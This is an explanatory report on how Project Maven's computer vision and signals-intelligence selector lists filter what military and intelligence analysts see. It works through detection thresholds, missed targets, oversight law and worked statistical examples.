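# How triage algorithms decide what military and intelligence analysts see

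## How machines came to read sensor data before people do

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect far more images, video and intercepted communications than their staff can look at, so software goes over the material first. It marks some items, called flags or alerts, for human attention. The rest make up the discard pile, and may sit in an archive or be lost. This automatic selection of what a person will see, and in what order, is sensor triage. Analysts then study the images or messages that reach them and report what they find.

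Most public information is about the United States, especially Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with drone video. It has since produced the Maven Smart System, now the Pentagon's flagship AI software.

### More footage than viewers

In 2010 the US Air Force's intelligence chief, David Deptula, predicted that the service would end up "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) printed the quote with charts from a RAND study of drone video. Watching the video from one round-the-clock patrol over a single area took a crew of 30, in addition to the pilots, sensor operators and maintenance staff, according to The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015).

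How much drone footage went unwatched is hard to establish. *The UAV Data Firehose* (2010) describes young analysts watching every second of drone video live at Langley Air Force Base and other centers, while only a small fraction of the archive saw any later use. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that a team working 24 hours a day could exploit only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody ever looked at most of what the sensors gathered. These accounts can both be roughly right. An analyst scanning a live feed for roadside bombs is not recording everything else in the frame, so most of the content can go unexamined even if someone is always watching. By 2017 there were also more drones, with more cameras.

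In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* doesn't show how the figure was calculated, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. At that rate, keeping up with one company's satellites would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview, that the NGA has about 16,000 staff of every kind.

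The supply of satellite imagery keeps growing. Maxar's chief executive told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that new satellites would let the company image more than 6 million square kilometers a day, roughly 4 percent of the Earth's land surface. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says such data could triple within five to ten years.

Very little of all this is of any interest. Whitworth compared the job with the face-matching camera at an airport, where the traveler's face fills about 80 percent of the picture. NGA's analysts look for objects that take up two hundred-thousandths of a percent of the field of view, which is one part in five million. (He warned that he had blurred the exact figure.)

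### Project Maven

*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a history and critique by NGA's former director for analysis, traces the ambition to automate the search back to Cold War satellite film. A change in weather, light or terrain could make the target-recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s fail. Deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labeled examples instead of following hand-written rules, made automation practical.

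On April 26, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to "augment or automate" the handling of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to start with software for object detection, classification and alerts, so directing analysts' attention was part of the plan from the start. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, thought that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

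Allen writes that experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow, data-heavy problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm, and that counting cars in drone footage seemed to fit. People labeled more than 150,000 images by hand to make the first training sets. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project began, at a cost of about $70 million.

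Project Maven's early aims were modest. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Tripling every analyst's output would cut the Maxar estimate from 31,000 analysts to about 10,000, still for only one company. At these volumes, software that only helps people watch faster would leave most of the material unwatched.

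Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over as the main contractor. NGA received the imagery side of the program in January 2023. The Maven Smart System grew out of Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts the history of those exercises. By May 2024, a five-year contract was set to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

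### The Maven Smart System today

Maven is the wider program, which includes the computer-vision models that find objects in imagery. Maven Smart System is the shared map and workspace where those findings appear alongside other data. CSIS cites a count of 179 data sources in the version that US Central Command used in 2024. When a model finds a possible target in satellite or drone video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Analysts confirm or reject the labels. A user can then pick a detected target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and order a strike, all within the Smart System.

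Part of the gain has nothing to do with looking at pictures. Cukor told an interviewer in 2026 that people used to spend something like 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. CSIS also quotes an assessment that about 20 people with the Smart System, in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. An exercise is kinder than a war, so the ratio deserves some caution. (Allen is a co-author of the CSIS piece, and his 2017 article was already enthusiastic; the two are not independent witnesses.)

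The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a program of record (an approved acquisition program in the Pentagon's budget) by the end of the fiscal year in September. NGA's computer-vision program already had that status.

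Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that Marines at every level of the covered commands have been able to get Maven accounts since October 1. In late November, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system. That same week, the Pentagon would not confirm who directs the program. Vincent (2026) adds in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the responsible office, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but its two top officials from its public website.

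### From the sensor to the decision

At a 2024 conference, Army general John Cogbill said the original exercise took in data, used machine learning to identify potential targets, and passed them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). A fuller version of this process has seven stages, and an object can drop out at any of them. Suppose a missile launcher stands under netting at the edge of a wood.

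1. Collection. People and scheduling software decide where satellites and drones point. If nothing passes over the wood, no image exists. Flags also feed back into this stage, since NGA sends alerts to collectors as well as analysts. A launcher that the software missed on Monday may for that reason get no closer look on Tuesday.
2. Transmission. The data has to travel over a link of limited capacity, and compression can blur a small object beyond recognition. Pierson counts processing aboard satellites among the advances now arriving. If a satellite sends down only its detections, frames without any may never reach the ground, and then no archive holds them either.
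3. Detection. A model goes over each frame and scores each patch for its resemblance to the things it learned to find. Patches that score above a threshold become flags, and where to put that threshold is a choice with large consequences. The netting may pull the launcher just under the line.
4. Classification. The software gives each detection a label from a fixed list. (Many models do this in the same pass as detection.) If the launcher comes out as "truck" and the user has asked to see only launchers, it stays off the screen.
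5. Ranking. Flags go into some order, by score, place or priority. Language models may add another layer here: a former Maven technology chief says, in an interview that CSIS cites, that they can absorb thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. The launcher may have a flag and still sit so far down the list that nobody opens it before the shift ends.
6. Human review. An analyst confirms or rejects the labels. Rejecting a correct one loses the launcher. So does overlooking it in an image where the yellow boxes surround other things.
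7. Decision. A commander works from a map of validated objects. A launcher lost at any earlier stage is simply missing from it, and the map looks just as it would if the wood were empty.

Satellite orbits, limited bandwidth and reviewer fatigue caused information to be missed long before machine learning. Maven handed software mainly the steps between collecting data and making the final decision. Whitworth insists that the Smart System is an aid to decisions and "not a decision-maker", with accountability resting on the commander. That may well be accurate about the final decision, but it leaves open how much the software has settled by the time the commander looks.

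### Four outcomes

Each item the software processes has one of four outcomes. The invented example below has 100,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a target.

| | Target present | No target |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the tile | 90 hits | 999 false alarms |
| Software does not flag it | 10 missed detections | 98,901 correct discards |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that contain a target: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1 percent.
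- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free items that it flags anyway: 999 of 99,900, or 1 percent.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90 of 1,089, or about 8 percent.

If one tile in 1,000 contains a target, a filter with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-alarm rate will be wrong in about eleven of every twelve flags. Empty tiles so outnumber targets that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

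The analyst who reviews flags sees only the 1,089 tiles in the top row of the table. Checking them gives a good measure of precision but not of sensitivity, because the 10 missed detections are among the 98,911 tiles the software did not flag. A unit could measure its precision accurately without knowing whether the software finds nine targets in ten or four in ten. On its public page, NGA describes models that "meet or exceed human detection" but gives no figure for precision or sensitivity, though it has begun a pilot scheme to accredit such models.

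Analysts can reject the software's false alarms, but they cannot recover its missed detections because they never see those items.

Analysts can still find some of them later if someone keeps the data. Whitworth says that his analysts hate to delete anything and that they make most of their discoveries well after the original collection, when a hint from another source sends them back to the archive. Without such a hint, an analyst has no reason to suspect the wood or reopen Monday's picture of it.

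The filter is mostly not a loss compared with the past, because before automation nobody saw most of this material. If analysts looked at 1,089 of the same 100,000 tiles at random, they would find one target on average, whereas the 1,089 tiles the software flags contain 90. Real analysts never picked at random, and a good one who knew where launchers are usually hidden would find more than one, but would have to do far better than that to match the software.

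Pierson, whose account runs to January 2026, complains that American intelligence and defense organizations still rely mostly on people to scan imagery by hand, and considers the slow adoption of computer vision a strategic weakness. Where that is so, an analyst still has some chance of seeing a launcher that software didn't flag.

Automated triage probably does change what kind of material gets missed, however. When there were too few analysts to watch all the footage, some went unwatched largely regardless of what it showed. A trained model misses the things that look least like its training examples, and it tends to miss the same kinds of things every time, so an adversary that can use camouflage has good reason to find out what they are.

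## Keyword selectors and dictionaries in signals intelligence

Agencies that intercept communications used computers to screen messages before analysts saw them, decades before anyone did the same with drone video. Their method is far simpler than a neural network. An agency draws up a list of selectors, such as phone numbers, addresses and keywords. A computer compares the traffic with the list, and analysts get what matches. A plain match needs no threshold, and an analyst can usually tell why an item was selected. Misses are just as easy to explain, because a missed message contained nothing on the list.

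### Watch lists and dictionaries

During the Cold War, agencies kept watch lists of people and organizations and picked out the messages that mentioned them. Clerks did much of the matching by eye until telegrams moved to magnetic tape and computers could take over. By the 1990s, ECHELON, an interception network run by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, applied the same idea on a larger scale. The European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found no formal proof of the network but considered its existence "no longer in doubt". James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had already told Europeans that "it's true that we use computers to sort through data by using keywords", as quoted in Telepolis' *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up*.

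Staff called the lists dictionaries. The New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager, whose book the inquiry examined, described how each of the five agencies placed its own categories in the computers at its partners' stations. Each category covered one subject, such as a particular country's diplomatic cables, and had a set of search terms. When a message matched, the computer marked it with the category's code and sent it to the agency that had requested it. An analyst in Wellington would open a batch of results on a numbered subject but could not see the other messages the dish had received.

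The most useful public figures from the period come from the inquiry's rapporteur, Schmid (2001), whose *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception of ... communications* uses the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, as its example. In 2000, about 10 million international communications went to or from Germany every day. About 800,000 of them traveled by satellite, and the BND put roughly 75,000 of those through its search engine. It therefore ran its search terms against less than 1 percent of the total traffic.

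The BND had about 2,000 search terms on nuclear proliferation, 1,000 on the arms trade, 500 on terrorism and 400 on drug trafficking. The G10 Committee, a supervisory body, had to authorize them in advance. The terms worked only on faxes and telexes, because computers could pick out a voice they had been trained on but could not yet recognize the words of an arbitrary speaker. The BND discarded anything without a match, which it had no legal basis to analyze.

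Schmid adds that the procedure had relatively little success with terrorism and drugs. This is probably because someone ordering a centrifuge part has to describe it to get the right one, while a smuggler can use any name for the goods that the buyer has agreed to.

### From the cable to the index

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the parliamentary body that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, described in detail how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, filters internet traffic. Almost every number in the account is blacked out, but the order of the steps is clear. Suppose two people send emails on the same evening, one from an address on GCHQ's list and one from an address unknown to any agency.

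GCHQ can collect either email only if it travels over a link the agency is monitoring. Cables carry separate channels called bearers, of which there were about 100,000 worldwide; one transatlantic cable held 47. GCHQ could access a small percentage of them and had the resources to process only a fraction of those at any one time. It chose which to process by the likely intelligence value of their traffic, after sampling each for a few seconds or minutes. It misses everything on the other bearers, however suspicious. Nobody can predict the route an email will take, so GCHQ can miss the one from the listed address as easily as the other.

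GCHQ runs two main processes on the bearers it has chosen. The first compares traffic, almost as it flows past, with a list of identifiers that belong to known targets. Lawyers and officials often call these identifiers strong selectors. GCHQ stores an email that matches and discards one that does not. It may still keep some information about a discarded email, because it also collects communications data (who contacted whom, when and where) and extracts the part most likely to be useful. The committee was surprised to learn that bulk interception was valuable to GCHQ mainly for this kind of information, more than for what people had written.

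The second process is more likely to pick up messages from unknown senders. It covers far fewer bearers and first applies selection rules that discard most of the traffic. The rules are secret, but they probably remove bulky material of little value; the committee cites the nearly 139,000 hours of YouTube video watched every minute. Computers then search the remaining traffic for combinations of three or four criteria. In a hypothetical case, an email in a certain language, sent from a certain town with an unusual piece of software, could match even if nobody knows who wrote it.

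Requiring a message to meet several criteria at once greatly reduces false alarms, but it also excludes more relevant messages. If each of four criteria holds for 90 percent of relevant messages, independently of the others, all four hold for only about 66 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the search would miss about a third of them.

Analysts see the matches as an index, a table much like a page of search-engine results, and use its entries to decide which items to open. They can write further complex searches of the same kind, but they cannot browse, and they cannot search for or read anything outside the index. They leave most of the items in the index unopened.

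The email from the listed address faces a similar shortage of readers. Even among messages that match a known target's selector, analysts never look at the vast majority, and GCHQ deletes stored content after a set period. The Intelligence and Security Committee called the proportion "striking". (It is one of the blacked-out numbers.)

### What a list leaves out

A selector finds only what someone has already thought to search for. If a target buys a new phone, a list of numbers will miss it until someone links the new number to the target's name. Keywords about explosives miss people who call a bomb a cake. Adding more keywords is of limited help because common words match too many messages. The specialist blog post *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015) explains that the BND rarely uses keywords for this reason, since "bomb" on its own would give analysts too many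 irrelevant messages. Narrower terms return a manageable number of messages but miss people who phrase things differently.

Spelling causes misses too. A single email address can appear in up to 20 forms, since some internet protocols replace the @ sign with a code such as %40. Software can generate these variants, and each one counts as a selector, so 2,195 identifiers belonging to European government bodies, mostly email addresses, became 22,024 selectors. Variants of names from another alphabet are harder to generate. Newspapers spelled the former Libyan leader's name Gaddafi, Qadhafi or Kadafi, and a relative may use a nickname that no program would derive from any of these. Schmid counted language among the limits of filtering, along with computing capacity and, above all, the small number of analysts available to read the results.

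An image classifier with a fixed list of classes has a similar limit, but it can respond to a vehicle that resembles its training examples. A selector for an email address does not match an address that differs by one letter.

Intelligence agencies can partly make up for gaps in their selector lists by storing far more data than the lists call for and searching it later. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study for the US government, describes how this works with phone records. An analyst starts from a "seed", an identifier already linked to a possible threat, and looks up every number in contact with it, then perhaps the numbers in contact with those. Analysts can also use related techniques to look for the new number of a target who keeps changing phones. If he throws away his phone but keeps calling the same four people, a database of everyone's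 calls might reveal his new number, which a list of his old numbers would not.

The National Research Council concluded that no software technique can fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past once a new target becomes known, because records that were never kept can't be searched. But bulk collection also stores information about a great many people who will never be of any interest. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, had judged that drawback too great to justify the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The council saw no conflict between the two conclusions because it had answered a technical question and the board a legal and political one.

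Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee argued that targeted methods work only on known threats and that bulk methods are essential for discovering new ones. This seems right for unknown people who are in touch with a known target or whose behavior fits a pattern someone has described, but it is less convincing for everyone else. If everything is stored, an analyst can search for those people later, but only after someone thinks of a suitable query.

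### The selectors Germany ran for the NSA

In 2004 the United States handed over its satellite interception station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, to the BND. In return the BND shared what the station collected with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which supplied selectors for its own targets. By 2013 the NSA had supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors. German law did not allow the BND to collect Germans' communications for the NSA, so it had to check the lists. It did this by hand at first and from 2008 with a program called DAFIS.

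DAFIS screened selectors by matching them against other selectors, so like any selector list it missed what nobody had listed. Its first stage blocked plainly German identifiers, such as email addresses ending in .de and phone numbers starting with 0049. The second stage blocked foreign identifiers that the BND already knew Germans were using, and the third blocked a small set whose use would harm "German interests". A German's Hotmail address got through unless somebody at the BND had noticed that a German was using it. Selectors for other European governments also got through, because the BND did not set the program to block them until November 2013. Of the European government selectors that it eventually rejected, 87 percent had been active for more than 100 days.

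Members of the German parliament's inquiry into NSA spying asked to see the rejected selectors. The government refused, and the two sides agreed on a special investigator, the former federal judge Kurt Graulich, who reported in October 2015. The largest list he examined had 39,082 rejected selectors, and 62 percent of the identifiers behind them belonged to government agencies in the European Union. DW's *Mass NSA targeting of EU?* (2015) reported that he found targets in two-thirds of EU countries. Graulich considered this a serious breach of the agreement between the two services.

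It remains unclear why the NSA wanted these targets. Only its own staff could see the reasons attached to the internet selectors, so for years the BND had run millions of search terms without knowing what they were for. It stopped using them in May 2015. Graulich also could not establish how much the selectors had collected, since the BND generally passed matches on to the NSA and stored them only briefly. The amount may have been small, because Bad Aibling intercepted satellite links from crisis regions such as Afghanistan and parts of Africa, and a selector for an official in Paris would match only when the official's messages went over one of those links. The 39,082 rejected selectors are evidence only of what the NSA asked for.

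The BND's own lists had the same problem. In mid-October 2015, its president and a senior official told parliament's intelligence oversight panel, the PKGr, that the service had been using its own selectors connected with EU and NATO countries. German media later reported about 3,300 improper targets, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND*. The BND's leadership would in future have to approve politically sensitive selectors.

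### The courts and the choice of selectors

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the German constitution protects the privacy of foreigners abroad; Graulich had assumed it did not. The court found the law on the BND's foreign surveillance unconstitutional. It also addressed the Bad Aibling problem, ruling that if the BND uses a partner's search terms and automatically passes on the matches, it must carefully check both the terms and the matches. A new BND law, with an independent oversight council, took effect in January 2022.

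The leading European case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The court's Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but held unanimously that the British system violated the right to privacy (*UK surveillance regime*, 2021). 11KBW (2021), a London barristers' chambers, summarizes the three main failings. Nobody independent of the government authorized the warrants. The warrant applications did not show the minister which categories of selectors GCHQ would use. And GCHQ could use a strong selector linked to an identifiable person without prior internal authorization.

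Naming a category of selector means stating, for example, that GCHQ will search by email address or phone number. The European Court of Human Rights did not require the full list of selectors, which is long and changes constantly. For selectors tied to identifiable people, the court also required someone to verify separately and objectively, before each selector is used, that it is justified.

The judgment concerned British rules as they stood in November 2017. As of 2026, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, amended in 2024, governs bulk interception in the UK. It deals with the first failing by requiring a judicial commissioner to approve each warrant that a minister issues. In Germany, the Constitutional Court found fault in October 2024 with the rules for searching international traffic for signs of cyberattacks, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to replace them.

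All these safeguards are meant to stop agencies from collecting too much. The Strasbourg court tests a bulk interception system against eight criteria, which cover such things as the grounds for a warrant, the handling of intercepted material, time limits and independent supervision. None of the criteria covers how many relevant messages the selectors miss. This is unsurprising, since courts hear complaints from people who fear that someone has read their messages.

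Some of the safeguards also make it harder to count missed detections. The BND could not lawfully analyze the faxes that matched nothing, and GCHQ's analysts cannot open an item outside the index. The direct way to estimate what a filter misses is to sample what it discards, but here that would mean reading private messages because nothing had marked them as suspicious.

After an attack, overseers ask what an agency missed, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee did when it investigated the 2013 murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London. But such an inquiry starts with a known killer and works backward through the records, so it can explain one failure in detail but not show how many others there are. Satellite pictures of empty countryside raise much weaker privacy objections, so the law is a poor excuse for not checking them for things the agency missed.

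## Detection thresholds and the number of targets they discard

A phone number is either on a selector list or not, but an image detector has to score each possible object because a launcher under netting looks partly like a launcher and partly like the surrounding trees. The threshold score for keeping an object largely determines how many real targets are discarded.

### From pixels to a score

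Software usually cuts a large satellite image into tiles and runs each one through a neural network. The network combines the pixel values layer by layer, using weights that developers set by training it on labeled examples. It then proposes boxes that might contain an object and calculates a number, z, for each box and each class of object. A last step converts z into a score between 0 and 1, often with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), so a z of 2 becomes 0.88 and a z of −2 becomes 0.12.

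With a threshold of 0.50, a launcher on an open road that scores 0.93 gets a yellow box. The launcher under netting scores 0.48 and gets no box, and neither does a patch of grass that scores 0.02. The analyst's screen therefore doesn't show that the netting scored far higher than the grass.

### Signal detection theory and the ROC curve

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, building on wartime work with radar. In this theory, the scores can be drawn as two hill-shaped curves, one for empty tiles and one, further to the right, for tiles with targets. The threshold is a vertical line through both. Targets to its left are missed detections, and empty tiles to its right are false alarms. Where the curves overlap, some empty tiles score higher than some targets, so no threshold can separate all the targets from all the empty tiles.

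Signal detection theory separates the quality of a detector from the choice of threshold. Quality is the distance between the peaks of two score distributions, one for empty tiles and one for tiles with targets. Psychologists call this distance d′ and measure it in standard deviations. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, with peaks two standard deviations apart, a threshold that lets through 1 percent of empty tiles catches 37 percent of targets. With peaks three standard deviations apart, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate catches 75 percent. A sharper camera or better training data can increase d′, but moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms.

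A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every possible threshold, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the software flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal line.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen empty tile. This area is a poor guide when targets are rare, because almost all of it comes from thresholds that nobody could use. The usable thresholds lie in a thin strip at the left edge, since a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on a million tiles already means about 50,000 false alarms.

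### The price of a miss

The best point on the curve depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a tile contains a target, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed detection. A flag is wasted only if the tile is empty, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average. Not flagging costs p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

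p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this derivation and credits it to Elkan. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being a target. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

The rule works only if p is a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores have to be calibrated, not just in the right order. If they are calibrated, about one in 100 of the tiles that score 0.01 should contain a target. With overconfident scores, a threshold based on costs no longer guarantees the expected error rates, according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026).

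A detector's scores can become miscalibrated simply because targets are rarer in use than they were in training. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of target tiles and empty ones, and an agency uses it where one tile in 10,000 contains a target. In training, a score of 0.99 meant odds of 99 to 1 that a tile contained a target. In use, the odds are about 10,000 times lower, so the same score means a chance of roughly 1 percent. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a formula for the correction, which in this case would move a threshold of 0.5 to 0.9999. But the formula requires knowing how common targets are, and an army rarely knows how many launchers its enemy has hidden in a region. Snow or a new camera can also shift the scores, and British breast-screening researchers have had to recalibrate a threshold for local equipment.

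The consequences of errors are no easier to estimate. Most false alarms waste a little of an analyst's time, but if there are too many, people may stop using the software, and then it detects nothing. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that early models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, and that operators stopped using them.

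Human reviewers occasionally fail to catch a bad flag. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were friends on their way home from working at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, so a unit that scored it on vehicle detection would have counted the flag as a success.

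Missed detections can also kill civilians. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts how an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before an American drone strike. When the Maven team tried its software on the same video, the software detected the man in less than a second. This supports setting a low threshold for people, even where the threshold for trucks is high.

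The balance also changes with the place. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss an argument that Manson heard from people working on military AI: the armed forces would accept more error at sea than on land, and much more than in a city. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, a false alarm there is less likely to harm anyone, and whatever remains is more likely to be hostile. Both considerations favor acting on lower scores. (They concern whom to attack, though. The cost of showing an analyst one more picture is about the same everywhere.)

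### When staffing sets the threshold

In practice, the number of people available to check flags can matter more than any estimate of costs. In an example with invented numbers, a detector processes 1,000,000 image tiles a day, 100 of which contain a target, and the analysts can review 2,000 flags.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.0019 |
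| Targets flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,900 |
| Total flags | 10,089 | 1,960 |
| Targets not flagged | 10 | 40 |

At the low threshold, there are five times as many flags as the analysts can handle. If they opened 2,000 at random, they would see about 18 targets. Raising the threshold until they can open every flag in a working day leaves 1,960 flags, including 60 targets. The higher threshold is clearly better with this staff, but nobody sees the other 40 targets.

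The people who review the flags will probably welcome the change, because it raises the share of flags that are real from one in 112 to one in 33.

The higher threshold removes 8,099 false alarms but also 30 targets, or one target for every 270 false alarms. A unit that makes this change treats a missed launcher as less than 270 times as bad as reviewing an empty tile. At a minute per tile, 270 reviews take four and a half hours. Few commanders would knowingly miss a missile launcher to save half a day of one analyst's time, but nobody has to present the choice to them that way. The unit would need 21 analysts to review everything at the low threshold and has about four, so whoever decided to hire four also made a decision about missed targets, perhaps without realizing it.

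This is arguably still the cost rule. When analysts have no time to spare, a false alarm not only takes up a minute but also displaces another flag that might have been real. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) builds a limit on resources into the choice of threshold in a similar way. This makes sensible use of the available staff, but it takes the size of that staff as given.

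Analysts also miss some real targets. If they confirm 80 percent of those that reach them, they find 48 of the 60, or 48 of the original 100. Because they see only what the software has flagged, the two sensitivities multiply (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48), and even perfect analysts would find only 60. At the low threshold, with enough staff to maintain the 80 percent rate, they would find 72. The actual total would probably be a little lower, because the software scores the extra 30 targets lower than the first 60, and some of them will be hard for people to recognize too.

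How often military units set thresholds this way is not public, but they certainly have reason to. In May 2025, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, spoke of using AI to sift through millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). Reviewing one million detections at a minute each would take more than 2,000 people a full eight-hour shift. Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

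### A measured trade-off in mammography

A team at UCLA tested Transpara, a commercial AI system for breast screening, at two thresholds. They ran it on 26,693 digital mammography exams from 2010 to 2019 and checked a cancer registry for diagnoses within a year of each exam. The software sorts exams into low, intermediate and elevated risk. When the team counted only elevated risk as positive, the software flagged 14.0 percent of the exams and caught 74.4 percent of the cancers, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). When they also counted intermediate risk, it flagged 41.8 percent of the exams and caught 94.0 percent of the cancers.

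Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the lower threshold added 7,365 false alarms to the 3,625 from the stricter one. The percentages imply that it also caught roughly 30 more cancers, which is more than 200 extra false alarms for each additional cancer. That ratio is close to the one in the invented example, even though cancers were far more common among these exams than targets are among the tiles.

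The radiologists who originally read the exams caught 88.6 percent of the cancers while flagging only 7.2 percent of the women. No threshold would have let the software match them. An ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so at the radiologists' lower false-alarm rate the software could have caught at most 74.4 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the radiologists, because doctors would usually find a small cancer within the year if a radiologist flagged it, and the study would then count it, whereas a cancer that only the software flagged counted only if it came to light in some other way.

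The UCLA team thinks radiologists can probably trust the software's low-risk ratings, because it missed few cancers and those tended to be small. This reasoning depends on women returning for screening every year. A detector of mobile launchers has less room for error, because a launcher may move within the hour.

Strict thresholds can discard most of the targets. Researchers tested 1,537 algorithms from a Radiological Society of North America mammography contest on 10,830 new exams. The median algorithm flagged 1.7 percent of cases and detected 27.6 percent of cancers. A combination of the three best algorithms detected 60.7 percent.

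### Accuracy figures for Maven

The best-known figures for Maven are from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. York (2024), in *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cited a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell to 30 percent in snow. *Point, click, destroy* adds that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. That review appeared in May 2026 but does not date these tests, so they may be no newer than the others.

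None of these figures comes with a false-alarm rate, and without one, a sensitivity of 60 percent could come from an excellent detector with a strict threshold or a bad detector with a lenient threshold.

Reports on the earliest models seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts their accuracy at about 80 percent one week into combat trials, while Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, that more than half of early detections were wrong. Both can be true, because "accuracy" may mean the share of all answers that are right, and when targets are rare, that share can be high even if most detections are wrong. In the tile example, software that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate.

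Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometer, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Ukraine covers about 600,000 square kilometers, so at that rate a single pass over the whole country would produce about 6 million false alarms. The analysts in the example would need more than eight years to review them. Kraus reports that the American soldiers using Maven passed 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians on their record day in 2022. They must have cut the material down drastically first, by searching small areas, raising thresholds or ignoring most of the boxes.

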